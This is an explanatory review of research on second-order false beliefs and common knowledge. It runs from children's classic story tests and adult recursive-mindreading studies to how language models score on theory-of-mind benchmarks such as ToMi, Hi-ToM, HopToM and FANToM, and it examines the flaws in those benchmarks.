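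To use this approach, a team needs to know roughly how reliable its messages are. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the relevant probability is often hard to determine in the situations the coordinated attack problem was meant to represent.

Sbardolini (2024), in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, accepts some of the arguments that ordinary people don't share common knowledge, but doesn't reject the theories that rely on it. He thinks the theories describe ideally rational people, who differ from us in kind, and so don't predict how we behave. On this view, the canteen players' failure to stick to the office is not evidence against these theories.

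### Saying it out loud

A public announcement can create common knowledge all at once. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about muddy children. Suppose Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's but not their own. Both know that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she doesn't know that he knows this.

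Their father says aloud that at least one of them is muddy, then asks each child whether they can prove that they themselves are muddy. Both say no. Alice now reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and when their father asks again, both say yes. Each child already knew what their father told them, but it helped because he told them together. It would not have helped if he had taken each child aside and told them separately without the other noticing.

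This is why Ben does better to tell Ana face to face than by text.

People act differently when a signal is public. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) describes earlier experiments by Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker (2014). Participants imagined being hunters who could each catch small game alone or try to meet and hunt a larger animal together. They were more likely to try to meet when a public smoke signal announced the large animal than when a series of one-way messages did. Bolander and colleagues add that in some of this research, people had trouble distinguishing different depths of shared knowledge.

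These choices don't show that people were reasoning about nested beliefs, because a public signal might trigger joint action without such reasoning. De Freitas and colleagues give the example of corals, which use the full moon as a cue to release their eggs and sperm at the same time. The researchers therefore asked people about the beliefs directly. In one study, 60 participants read stories in which Edward and Sally both learn of an event such as a car crash. When the two had witnessed it together, participants were on average 76% certain that Edward would think "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash". They were almost as certain, at 72.5%, about a thought with six layers.

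Participants also judged whether Edward and Sally would have grounds for a thought with 18 layers, which nobody could follow. When the two had witnessed the event together, 63% said they would. When only one of them knew that the other had found out, 23% still said so, although the story gave no grounds for it. In a second study, 57 people watched animations in which two security guards see someone spill coffee in a library. The corresponding figures were 89.5% when the guards could see each other and 17.5% when neither could see the other. Two of the three researchers also misjudged how many levels of belief one kind of story supported, which left a flaw in the second study's design until the third noticed.

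Far fewer people made this mistake than in the Canteen Dilemma, where 89% did. One likely reason is that arrows in the animations showed who could see whom, while the canteen players had to work out from arrival times what a colleague could rule out. Bolander and colleagues similarly contrast the Canteen Dilemma with the earlier experiments, in which researchers told people explicitly what the others knew. The loose wording of the canteen question may also explain part of the gap.

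## How is second-order false belief tested in people?

Researchers usually test second-order theory of mind by telling a story in which one character is wrong about what another believes, then asking what the mistaken character thinks or will say. The person taking the test is an onlooker who knows everything that happened, like a colleague who saw both Ana moving the part and Ben watching her through the window.

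### The ice cream story

Perner and Wimmer introduced the first test of this kind in 1985. Braüner and colleagues reprint the story, which goes as follows:

1. John and Mary are in the park, where a man is selling ice cream from a van. Mary has left her money at home, and the man tells her he will be in the park all afternoon.
2. Mary goes home. The man then tells John that he is moving to the church, where he may find more customers.
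3. On the way he passes Mary's house, and she learns from him where he is going. John doesn't know that they have spoken.
4. Later, John calls at Mary's house for help with his homework. Her mother says she has just gone to get an ice cream.

The experimenter says that John runs to look for Mary, and asks where John thinks she has gone. The right answer is the park. John and Mary both know the van is at the church, but John thinks Mary still expects to find it in the park. He is about to miss her for the same reason Ana missed Ben.

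To answer the question, a child has to work out what John thinks Mary believes about the van, and then where that belief would take her, even though the question doesn't mention her beliefs. A child who answers "the church" has said where Mary really went instead of where John thinks she went.

Children can also get this wrong because they have lost track of the story, so researchers add control questions about where the van is now (a reality question) and about earlier events (memory questions). Many also ask "Why?", because a child who guesses between the park and the church will be right half the time. A good answer is that John doesn't know Mary talked to the ice cream man.

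Scoring varies between studies. In *Desires and beliefs*, Bianco, Cornaggia and colleagues (2025) gave one point for the right answer to the second-order question and another for a correct reason. To get credit, a child also had to answer a first-order question and at least two control questions correctly. *Association Between Children's Theory of Mind and Responses to Insincere Praise* describes a stricter procedure, in which children who answer the first-order or reality question incorrectly are not asked the second-order one.

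Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge (2017), in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, were more lenient. They repeated the key parts of the story and the control questions up to three times, by which point every child had answered the controls correctly. They also graded the children's reasons, using categories based partly on Perner and Wimmer's. Children got two points for a reason that mentioned what a character knows or believes, and one point for any other correct reason, such as where the object was at first.

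### Why the age of passing varies

Sullivan, Zaitchik and Tager-Flusberg simplified the ice cream story in 1994. In their version, a mother has hidden a puppy in the basement for her son Peter's birthday. To keep it a surprise, she tells him that she got him a toy. Peter goes to the basement for his roller skates and finds the puppy, but his mother doesn't see this. His grandmother then phones and asks his mother whether Peter knows what he is really getting, and then what he thinks he is getting. The child being tested has to say how the mother will answer the second question, and the right answer is "a toy".

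According to Bianco and colleagues, children pass at about seven in studies using the ice cream story and at about five in studies using the simplified version. They point out that the two versions differ in length, in the number of characters and scenes, and in the feedback children get on the questions along the way. The grandmother's first question may also help, because it prompts the child to think about what the mother believes Peter doesn't know.

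The third common story is the one about the chocolate bar, whose plot the storeroom example follows. Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge gave both this story and the puppy story to 89 children in Ankara. These are the percentages who gave the right answer and a correct reason:

| | Puppy: answer | Puppy: reason | Chocolate: answer | Chocolate: reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger (about 4½ to 6½) | 56% | 22% | 46% | 39% |
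| Older (about 6½ to 9) | 85% | 29% | 69% | 54% |

More children got the puppy answer right, but fewer could explain it. This may be because "a toy" is what the mother told Peter, so a child can pass by repeating her words. The younger children's answers were also close to the 50% that guessing would produce, so the reasons they gave are better evidence that some of them understood.

Working memory also predicted the children's scores. The main predictor was a task in which they heard a series of sentences, judged whether each was true, and then recalled the last word of each in reverse order. Remembering a plain list of words was a weaker predictor. Following a story about nested beliefs similarly requires a child to keep one conclusion in mind while working out the next, so a child who can follow a short story may fail on a longer one.

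There is therefore no single age at which children acquire this ability. Braüner and colleagues say that typically developing children over six usually pass. Bianco and colleagues cite a success rate of about 65% at age seven and 100% by 11. But when they gave new stories of their own to 59 Italian children aged five to eight, every age group scored below 50% on the stories involving false beliefs. Children also had to answer two control questions correctly to score, so these results don't mean the children did worse than guessing.

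### What children say when they are wrong

Suppose a child hears the chocolate story, in which Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and his sister Ayla moves it to a toy box while he secretly watches. The experimenter asks where Ayla thinks Murat will look for it, and the child says "the toy box". The right answer is the drawer, but it is hard to tell why the child got it wrong. The child may have ignored everyone's beliefs and said where the chocolate is. Or the child may have worked out that Murat believes it is in the toy box, without considering what Ayla thinks he believes.

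Arslan and colleagues point out this flaw in their study of five-year-olds' errors, and use a version of the story that avoids it. After Ayla and Murat have left the room, their mother finds the chocolate and moves it to the TV stand. Each answer now points to a different way of reasoning:

| Answer | What the child has worked out | Order of theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| TV stand | where the chocolate is | zero |
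| Toy box | where Murat thinks it is | first |
| Drawer | where Ayla thinks Murat thinks it is | second |

They also used shopping stories with the same structure. A girl tells her brother that she is going to buy chocolate-chip cookies, their mother tells him that the sale has only apple pies, and the girl comes home with muffins. The experimenter asks what the girl would say her brother thinks she bought. The right answer is the cookies. A child who says "apple pie" has given the brother's real belief, and a child who says "muffins" has named what the girl bought.

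Seventy-nine Dutch five- and six-year-olds each answered second-order questions about two stories. Seven answered correctly for both stories and were left out of the error analysis. The other 72 gave 119 wrong answers, of which 65% were first-order answers, 29% gave the real state of affairs, and the rest were "I don't know". The children could handle a single layer of belief, since they answered 81% of the first-order questions correctly in the chocolate stories and 93% in the shopping stories.

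Only 17% of the 72 children's answers were right. Including the seven who passed raises this to about 25%, still much lower than the younger Ankara children's scores. One likely reason is that the third location makes it harder to guess correctly.

Arslan and colleagues had predicted the pattern of errors with a computer model of how children learn. The model starts by answering with the object's real location. When it is told "wrong", it stores a strategy one level higher, and over many attempts its answer moves from the TV stand to the toy box and then to the drawer. A rival model only becomes less likely to reuse a failed strategy. It alternates between the first two answers before settling on the third, so it didn't predict that most errors would be one level too low. Both models learned from the word "wrong" alone, and early results from a training study suggest that children can too.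 If so, many five-year-olds fail from lack of practice.

The experimenter always asked the first-order question just before the second-order one, so some children may have repeated their last answer. Arslan and colleagues doubt this, because another study found a different pattern among children of the same age in low-income preschools. About 60% of those children's answers gave the real location, and only about 20% were one level too low. Arslan and colleagues suggest the difference reflects family income and schooling, since the children they tested came from a high-performing school in a well-off area. The finding may therefore not hold for five-year-olds in general.

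In the storeroom, an onlooker who made the more common Dutch error would see that Ben knows the part is on shelf B, and would assume that Ana knows he knows. They would expect Ana to go to shelf B and would see no reason to warn anyone.

### A test in which children have to act

Grueneisen and colleagues tested whether children use this kind of reasoning when they need to coordinate. They showed 52 pairs of six-year-olds four boxes of gummy bears. A box released its sweets only if both children put a ball into it. Pictures showed that three boxes held two gummy bears each and one held four. During practice rounds, the children learned to choose the box with the most sweets without talking or seeing each other's choices.

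For the test, the second child left the room. The experimenter told the first child that he had mixed up the pictures and that the four gummy bears were really in a different box. The first child then had to choose between that box and the marked one, where the second child would presumably still expect them to be.

Meanwhile, the second child watched all this on a monitor outside. Another experimenter explained what was happening and switched off the monitor before the first child chose. Both children knew where the four gummy bears were, but the first child thought that the second didn't know. To meet the first child at the marked box, the second child had to recognise this mistake and ignore the better box.

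Children might also choose the marked box out of habit or because they had forgotten about the mix-up. To check for this, Grueneisen and colleagues gave half the pairs two balls per child, so that each child could open a box alone. These are the percentages who chose the marked box:

| | Needed the partner | Could open a box alone |
|---|---|---|
| First child (first-order reasoning) | 55.7% | 7.7% |
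| Second child (second-order reasoning) | 46.2% | 19.2% |

Each cell had 26 children. The first figure is probably a misprint for 57.7%, or 15 children, because no whole number out of 26 gives 55.7%. For the second children, the counts are 12 and 5. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, so the evidence for second-order reasoning is weaker than for first-order reasoning.

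The children's explanations strengthen this evidence. The experimenters asked 11 of the 12 second children who chose the marked box to explain their choice, and five referred to what their partner believed. None of the children who chose another box mentioned their partner, and most talked about the sweets. So at least a few six-year-olds can recognise a second-order false belief and act on it.

The experimenter helped the second child, though, by explaining that the first child didn't know anyone was watching and would probably choose whichever box they expected the second child to choose. The second child only had to work out which box that was. Before choosing, the second children also answered questions about the situation, including whether their partner knew they had been watching. They got at least 90% of these right, and the experimenter corrected any mistakes.

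Even so, over half of the second children didn't choose the marked box. Grueneisen and colleagues suggest that some couldn't resist the bigger reward, or had trouble keeping so much in mind at once. They also mention that children of this age like to gamble on large payoffs.

But the gamble may have been a good one. As in the storeroom, a child choosing between a shared 2 and a shared 4 should settle for the 2 only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to choose it. Only about 58% of the first children did. A second child who knew this could expect about 1.2 gummy bears from the marked box, and more from the box with four if at least eight of the remaining 11 first children chose it. A second child could therefore understand the partner's mistake and still doubt that the partner would act on it. The first children had less reason to gamble, because they had just seen their partner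 learn to go by the pictures.

Children do much worse when they have to outwit someone than when they cooperate. Grueneisen and colleagues describe a computer game in which nine- and ten-year-olds reliably anticipated an opponent's next move, but not when they also had to consider what the opponent expected them to do. Cooperation may come more naturally to children, or they may have more practice at it. The questions before the choice may also have guided their reasoning.

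### Adults and longer chains of belief

Most adults can follow the children's stories, so researchers test them with more layers of belief. The best-known test is the Imposing Memory Task, which Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall introduced in 1998. People hear or read a short story about several characters, then judge whether statements about it are true. Some statements are about the characters' thoughts and feelings, nested in more and more layers, and others test memory for the facts. Street and colleagues later adapted this format for language models.

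Adults seem to do very well on such tests. *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?* (Wilson, Hruby and colleagues, 2023) reports that in earlier studies most adults managed four or five levels and some managed up to eight. A level is one character's mental state, so a question about what Ana thinks Ben thinks has two levels. However, *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood* found that adolescents and young adults understood the first two levels of the Imposing Memory Task better than the rest, and that the third seemed to be a large step up from the second.

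Wilson and colleagues argue that the high scores come partly from shortcuts, because a person can follow only part of a chain of beliefs and still get the right answer. They examined a nine-level statement that says Frank realised that Betty wanted Brian to think that Frank believed something, and continues in this way for five more levels. The right answer is "false", but 14 of the 16 ways to shorten the chain by starting at one end and stopping early also give "false". More than half of the questions in two earlier studies had similar problems.

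Wilson and colleagues wrote new stories to block these shortcuts. In one of them, a boy called Peter leaves a drawing in a box and goes indoors. His sister Mary hides it behind a bush. The adults then see the wind blow it under the car, but Mary doesn't. Mum goes inside. Dad tells Mary to put the drawing in the kitchen, but on the way in, Gran tells her to take it to Mum's study. Mary instead finds Peter, and they press the drawing in a book on the living-room shelf. Peter later moves it to his bedroom. The question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is.

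There are seven possible answers, and stopping early usually leads to a wrong one:

| Part of the chain followed | Answer |
|---|---|
| Gran thinks | Mum's study |
| Dad thinks Gran thinks | kitchen |
| Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | under the car |
| Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | behind the bush |
| Peter thinks | Peter's bedroom |
| Peter thinks Mary thinks | living-room shelf |
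| The whole chain | the little box |

Someone can still take a shortcut by working out only where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks the drawing is. That already gives the answer, the little box, and the last two layers don't change it. By the measure of effective order described earlier, the question has an order of three, even though it names five people.

In the first experiment, 66 adults answered five-level questions about two stories of the old kind and two of the new kind. They chose each answer from seven options and could reread the story while answering. They got 80% right on the old stories but only 17% on the new ones, where guessing would have given 14%. Offering $4 for a perfect score made no clear difference.

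A second experiment used only the new stories. Thirty people got no special help and answered 15% of the five-level questions correctly. Another 30 could earn £10 for answering everything correctly, and the researchers encouraged them to take their time and use pen and paper. They also worked up to the full question one layer at a time. This group got 45% right, so the questions were not impossible. The experiment can't show which kind of help mattered.

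The new stories are also more complicated, with five characters instead of four, and one is much longer than the rest. These differences could explain some of the drop in scores. Even with help, most people got both stories right only at the first two levels, and some still got the two-level questions wrong.

Many six-year-olds can answer a two-level question, so it may seem odd that adults had trouble with one. Wilson and colleagues explain this by the number of possibilities. With *A* people, *L* locations and *R* levels, they count

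*AL*(*AL* − *L*)^(*R*−1)

combinations of who might think what. For two levels, this gives 8 in a story with two characters and two locations, like the chocolate story, and 980 in the story about Peter's drawing. People surely don't consider all 980, but they have many more ways to go wrong.

### From passing a test to working in a team

People who pass these tests can recognise a second-order false belief when someone lays out the events and asks about it. The tests don't show whether they would notice one unprompted. In the ice cream story, the narrator says twice that John doesn't know Mary talked to the man. In the storeroom, Ben has to notice for himself that Ana didn't look up at the window, and then realise that it matters.

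The box game comes closer to teamwork, but it doesn't test whether children notice a partner's mistake either, because the experimenter pointed out the first child's mistake. It is also hard to judge understanding from the children's actions, since a second child who went for the four gummy bears may not have understood, or may have understood and gambled. A smaller difference between the rewards would make gambling less attractive, so a wrong choice would be better evidence of a failure to understand.

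Scores on longer chains may have little bearing on teamwork, since Ben needs only two levels to predict what Ana will do. The more relevant finding is that some adults failed at two levels when the story had five people and seven locations. A busy team may have to keep track of at least that many people and things, with no written story to reread.

Teammates may also learn to coordinate without reasoning this deeply. Wilson and colleagues describe a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Perfectly rational players would all choose zero. Most first-time players pick something between 20 and 35, which takes about two steps of reasoning, but their choices move towards zero with repeated play. They can base each choice on the last round's result without thinking through the whole chain. Experience doesn't always help,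 though. Players of the Canteen Dilemma hardly changed their choices for the arrival times that caused most of the trouble.

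## What do language models' scores on these tests show?

The best language models now pass short-story tests like the ones psychologists give to children. They make many more mistakes on longer stories in which characters have seen different things, though their scores also depend on how researchers ask the questions. Few of the popular tests show much about how well models handle second-order false beliefs, because a model can often answer correctly without taking into account that one character is wrong about what another believes.

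### Familiar stories and small changes

Kosinski (2024) tested models on forty stories about first-order false beliefs. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote them by hand, so that the models could not have memorised them. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

Ullman (2023) made small changes that take the false belief out of such stories. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. After changes like this, GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the person had the false belief. Van Duijn and colleagues (2023) found a similar weakness at second order. GPT-4 passed the original Sally and Anne story about what one character thinks another believes, but did not always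 pass reworded versions.

One possible reason is contamination, meaning that the model's training data included the test. The classic stories and their answers are widely available online. Changing the names and objects helps only partly, because a model may still match the plot to the original and give the usual answer.

Newer models are much harder to fool. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude all got full marks on three second-order Sally and Anne stories, for both their answers and their reasons. De Haan and colleagues also wrote fourteen new questions based on Ullman's changes. On ten of them, Claude got full marks with reasoning on and 70% with it off. No model got more than half marks on the other four.

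In one of those four, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu will look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues marked this wrong, saying that the difference from the classic story is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. Presumably they mean that Adu would see at a glance that the flower was gone. Claude did follow the familiar plot, but its answer isn't absurd, since the chest may well be the first place Adu looks.

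### Scores as high as adults'

Street and colleagues wrote seven new stories, each about 200 words long, to avoid using familiar ones. Each story came with ten true-or-false statements about what the characters thought, felt or wanted, and ten about plain facts. In April 2023, 29,259 adults in the UK each read one story and judged one statement. The researchers put the same statements to three Google models in February 2023, and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024, so even the latest results are nearly three years old.

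Their orders run from two to six and include the reader's own mental state, so a statement about what Ana thinks Ben thinks is third-order on their scale. These are the percentages correct for the two best models and for people:

| Order on Street and colleagues' scale | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| 3 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| 4 | 73 | 79 | 82 |
| 5 | 82 | 77 | 98 |
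| 6 | 93 | 71 | 82 |
| All | 89 | 84 | 90 |

Guessing would give 50%. One of the other models, LaMDA, answered "true" to everything and scored exactly that.

To compare people with models, Street and colleagues used the majority answer of about 50 people to each statement, so the human scores are not what a typical person would get. If each person had only a 60% chance of judging a statement correctly, the majority of 50 people would still be right about nine times in ten. GPT-4 therefore matched the majority answers of a group, which is more impressive than matching one average adult.

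However, people did better at the fifth order than at the fourth, and GPT-4 did better at the sixth. This is odd, because scores should keep falling if each extra layer makes a question harder. Street and colleagues suggest that people may start using a different mental process at the fifth order, and that GPT-4 may have learned this pattern from human writing. A simpler explanation is that the later statements do not actually require more layers of reasoning.

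### Counting events instead of layers

You and colleagues make this case in general in their October 2026 paper. Their measure, effective order, counts the different events that settle the beliefs in a question, instead of the people it names:

*r* = |{*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ}| ≤ *k*

Here *k* is the number of people named, and *s*ⱼ is the latest event that settles the belief of the first *j* people in the chain. An event settles what Ana thinks if it changed her belief. It settles what Ana thinks Ben thinks only if she knows about it and believes that he does too.

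The table applies this to the question "Where does Ana think Ben thinks the part is?" in three versions of the storeroom story. In each, Ana and Ben are together when they see the part on shelf A, and Ana later moves it to shelf B.

| What Ben does during the move | Settles what Ana thinks | Settles what Ana thinks Ben thinks | Effective order | Is Ana wrong about Ben? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches secretly | the move | seeing it on A together | 2 | yes |
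| Misses it | the move | seeing it on A together | 2 | no |
| Stands beside her | the move | the move | 1 | no |

Two of the versions need two events, but only the one with secret watching contains a second-order false belief. If Ben misses the move, Ana is right about what he thinks, so a reader who ignores her and reports what Ben thinks will get the right answer.

Some near-perfect scores come from questions that a model can answer without working out what one person thinks another believes. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models short texts such as "Ben thinks the cup is blue. Anna knows the cup is actually red", and asked what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The most capable models they tested, which included GPT-4o, made no errors. The texts mention both colours in random order, so a model can't pass by repeating the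 only colour or the last one. But Ben does think the cup is blue, so a model can pass by reporting his belief. Steele and colleagues call this a second-order false-belief test, although Anna has no false belief.

You et al. used effective order to check existing tests. ToMi is a set of computer-generated stories in the style of the Sally-Anne test, and Hi-ToM extends the format to four layers of belief. Only 36.2% of ToMi's 1,998 second-order questions and 40% of Hi-ToM's 120 have an effective order of two. In a newer test, ExploreToM, the figure is 6.6%. Just 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions depend on four different events.

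Many of the ToMi questions don't test second-order false beliefs because the two people saw the same event. Others don't because, although the people saw different things, the object didn't move in between. In two-thirds of Hi-ToM's second-order questions, the right answer is also where the object ends up or where the first person named thinks it is.

The answer keys have problems too. Hi-ToM includes every question twice, with slightly different instructions. For 35 of the 120 second-order questions, the two copies list different correct answers, so no model could get full marks by answering consistently.

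The same audit helps explain why scores on Street and colleagues' test didn't fall steadily as the statements got longer. At their third order, the average effective order is 1.07, so only one of the 14 statements depends on two events. At their sixth order, the average is just 2.00, and some of the statements describe a complicated thought that the story spells out. The audit by You and colleagues used a language model to identify the events in these stories, so the exact figures are less certain than those for the computer-generated tests.

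### Questions that need every layer

Next, You and colleagues built their own test, HopToM, deciding who sees what before they wrote the stories. They began with ten plots, with elements such as secret watching, deception and people who are present but not paying attention. They made ten versions of each plot and wrote each version as both a story and a dialogue, for 200 texts in total. Each text has one certified question at every order from one to five, and each layer of belief in a question depends on a different event. Models must answer in their own words.

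The table gives the percentages of correct answers when the researchers asked the models in September 2026 to answer without extended reasoning. The last row gives results from a small study with people.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
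| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Average of the four models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| 20 people | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The models struggled even with first-order questions, so part of the difficulty lies in following the stories. Two of the models did better on third-order questions than on second-order ones. All 200 questions at each order come from the same ten plots, so one or two awkward plots could lower the second-order scores in this way.

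In a study by You and colleagues, two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, made most of their second-order errors by giving the innermost person's real belief. In the storeroom example, this would mean answering "shelf B" because that is where Ben thinks the part is. Most of the Dutch five- and six-year-olds' errors were also one level too low.

The researchers also blocked these two models from using one paragraph of the story at a time. When a model had mistakenly given the answer to a shorter version of the question, that answer usually depended most on the paragraph that settles the shorter version. Hiding the paragraph it should have used made almost no difference. So the models had evidently picked out the wrong event rather than just guessed.

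You et al. also separated the questions that a shortcut can solve from those it can't. A shortcut means giving the object's real location, the belief of the first or last person named, or the answer to a shorter chain. If no shortcut gives the right answer to a second-order question, the outer person must be wrong about what the inner person believes, as Ana is about Ben. On second- to fifth-order questions combined, Gemma got 64% right when a shortcut worked and 10% when none did, while Qwen3 got 56% and 10%. Because these figures include the higher orders, the models may do better than 10% on second-order false beliefs alone.

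### How much depends on the way of asking

Telling the four larger models to reason step by step raised their average second-order score on the story versions to 62%. With extended reasoning, they averaged 60.5% at fourth order, about three times the score in the table. The low scores therefore reflect quick answers and do not set a limit on what the models can work out, though they still matter for an AI teammate that has to respond at once.

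Claude Opus 5.5 improved even more when it could choose from seven options, going from 35% to 89% on the certified questions about the stories, while GPT-6 Sol stayed at about 55%. You et al. point out that options can give clues and let a model eliminate wrong answers. But the wrong options often include tempting ones, such as the object's real location, so a model that doesn't know who saw what should still do poorly. Claude's 33% at second order therefore probably understates its ability.

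Steele and colleagues found the same sensitivity in much simpler models. Qwen2.5-7B answered 9% of their questions about Anna and Ben correctly before its developers trained it to follow instructions, and 94% afterwards. But the earlier version answered 99% correctly when prompted to state Ben's belief first and then Anna's view of it. It could already do both steps, but did not combine them without that prompt.

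### The people who took the same test

The 20 people did worse than the average model at almost every order, but the comparison is unfair to them. They had to answer nine questions about each of three stories without rereading, whereas the models were given the full text with every question. People got only 58.3% of the first-order questions right, which suggests that many had forgotten who saw what. The adults in Wilson and colleagues' first experiment could reread their stories and still did badly without the shortcuts, but their questions had five layers.

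The control questions are about the same stories, but a shortcut gives the right answer. At second order, people answered 76.7% of the controls correctly and 31.7% of the certified questions. They could not reread the stories for either set, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Letting a program keep the records

You et al. also propose a remedy called HopTrace. A language model reads the story once and lists the events in order, noting who saw each one and who knew that they had seen it. An ordinary computer program then answers questions from the list.

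The list for the storeroom would have two entries. In the first, Ana and Ben see the part on shelf A together. In the second, Ana moves it to shelf B, and Ben sees this without her knowing. To work out where Ana thinks Ben thinks the part is, the program searches the list backwards for an event she believes he knows about. It skips the move, finds the first entry and answers "shelf A".

The next table compares HopTrace with three ways of getting a model to reason in words. TimeToM tracks beliefs over time, and RecToM works through the layers recursively. Each needs more than 30 model calls per story, while HopTrace needs one. The figures are average percentages for the four larger models on the story versions.

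| Method | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| TimeToM | 67.5 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 42.5 |
| RecToM | 64.8 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 41.3 |
| HopTrace | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 |

HopTrace scores much higher on the deeper questions, but it has no clear advantage at second order, which matters most for predicting a teammate. With GPT-6 Sol, TimeToM scored 83% on second-order questions and HopTrace scored 70%. With Claude Opus 5.5, TimeToM scored 75% and HopTrace scored 65%.

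The program's remaining mistakes come mainly from the lists. When You and colleagues supplied correct lists for the ten original plots, the program answered all 90 questions correctly, up from 73.1% with the models' own lists. Accuracy fell by 23.5 percentage points when the lists left out who knew who else was watching. In the Ana and Ben example, the missing detail would be that she did not see him at the window.

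In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat keeping such records as preparation for theory of mind rather than part of it. They had GPT-4o translate stories into a formal list of actions, then used a program to work out what happened after each one. On MuMa-ToM, a test about several people acting and talking together, this raised GPT-4o's score from 41.8% to 88.8%, close to the 93.5% for people. Yi and colleagues conclude that such tests mostly measure how well a model can read a story and keep track of events, and only to a small extent how well it reasons about beliefs.

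But their program also records which people have seen each object and heard each remark. Working out what someone has seen is much of what Ben has to do to understand Ana's mistake. If that counts as theory of mind, the program did some of it for the model. The remaining mistakes also weren't mainly about tracking. In 27 of the 40 wrong answers that Yi and colleagues examined from two tests, the record of events was correct but the model still drew the wrong conclusion about what someone believed or wanted.

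### Conversations in which people come and go

Teammates usually learn what others know from conversation rather than from a narrator. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 256 conversations in which people leave and return. In one, Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever while Kailey is away getting coffee. The questions cover what breed Kailey thinks the dog is, who knows the breed, and whether each person knows it. On the strictest measure, a model gets credit only if it correctly answers every type of question about the same piece of information.

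GPT-4 scored at most 26.6% on this measure in 2023, even when it reasoned step by step. In a 2026 rerun on 174 of the 870 sets of questions, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and three other leading models scored above 60%. The human score of 87.5% comes from computer science students who answered only 32 sets, so their true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. The students also skipped the yes-or-no questions, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant for them, so they had fewer chances to make a mistake. People probably still score higher than the models, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

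FANToM does include second-order questions, such as what Linda thinks Kailey believes about the dog. In 2023, most models did better on these than on first-order questions. The second layer probably adds little work, because everyone in the conversation can see who leaves. Linda is right about what Kailey missed, so a model can answer by working out what Kailey knows. A high score here, too, would not show that a model can spot a second-order false belief.

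In some errors in the rerun, the model simply failed to track who was there. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, assumed that a man who joined late knew about a trip that the others had discussed before he arrived. In other cases, the model had a reasonable interpretation that differed from the answer key. GPT-5.5 left a man called Cash off a list of people who knew something, apparently because he had heard it but never said so. Someone can be present without paying attention, though most people would assume that Cash took it in.

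One disagreement between the model and the answer key involves a conversation about a New Year's Eve tradition. Collin describes the tradition while Elena is there, and then she leaves. Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there when he described it. The model answered that he believes she does know, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. If the model is right, Collin has a second-order false belief, and the key counts a correct answer as wrong. A language model wrote these conversations, so the mix-up over names may be an accident, but the tested model's answer still fits the text better.

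A grader who saw only the final answer could not tell this case from a real failure. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) therefore ask models to write out what each character believes, including beliefs about other characters. They found that some models answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but wrote that a character knew about an event that character had missed. Gemma-3 27B ranked second at writing out beliefs and ninth at answering questions. The exact scores for writing out beliefs are uncertain, because one language model produced most of the reference answers and another judged whether the models' answers matched them. Replacing the judge raised scores by 14 to 19 percentage points but hardly changed the models' ranking.

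In one example, Alice puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob leaves. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, yet also say that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. In fact, Bob wrongly thinks that Alice also believes it is in the box. Asking the model only where Bob will look would not reveal this mistake.

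## Do AI agents act on the beliefs they can report?

Some do, but a model's answers about a partner are a poor guide to how it will act. In several experiments, language models correctly predicted what a partner would do and then did not act on the prediction. In others, they acted about as well as they answered, or better.

Suppose an AI agent takes Ben's place in the storeroom. If it answers "shelf A" when asked where Ana thinks it thinks the part is, it shows literal theory of mind, the ability to correctly answer questions about what another agent believes. If it goes to shelf A to fetch Ana, or tells her that it saw her move the part, it shows functional theory of mind, the ability to act in ways that fit another agent's beliefs without first being asked about them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the difference between the two the knowing-doing gap.

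### Predicting rock without playing paper

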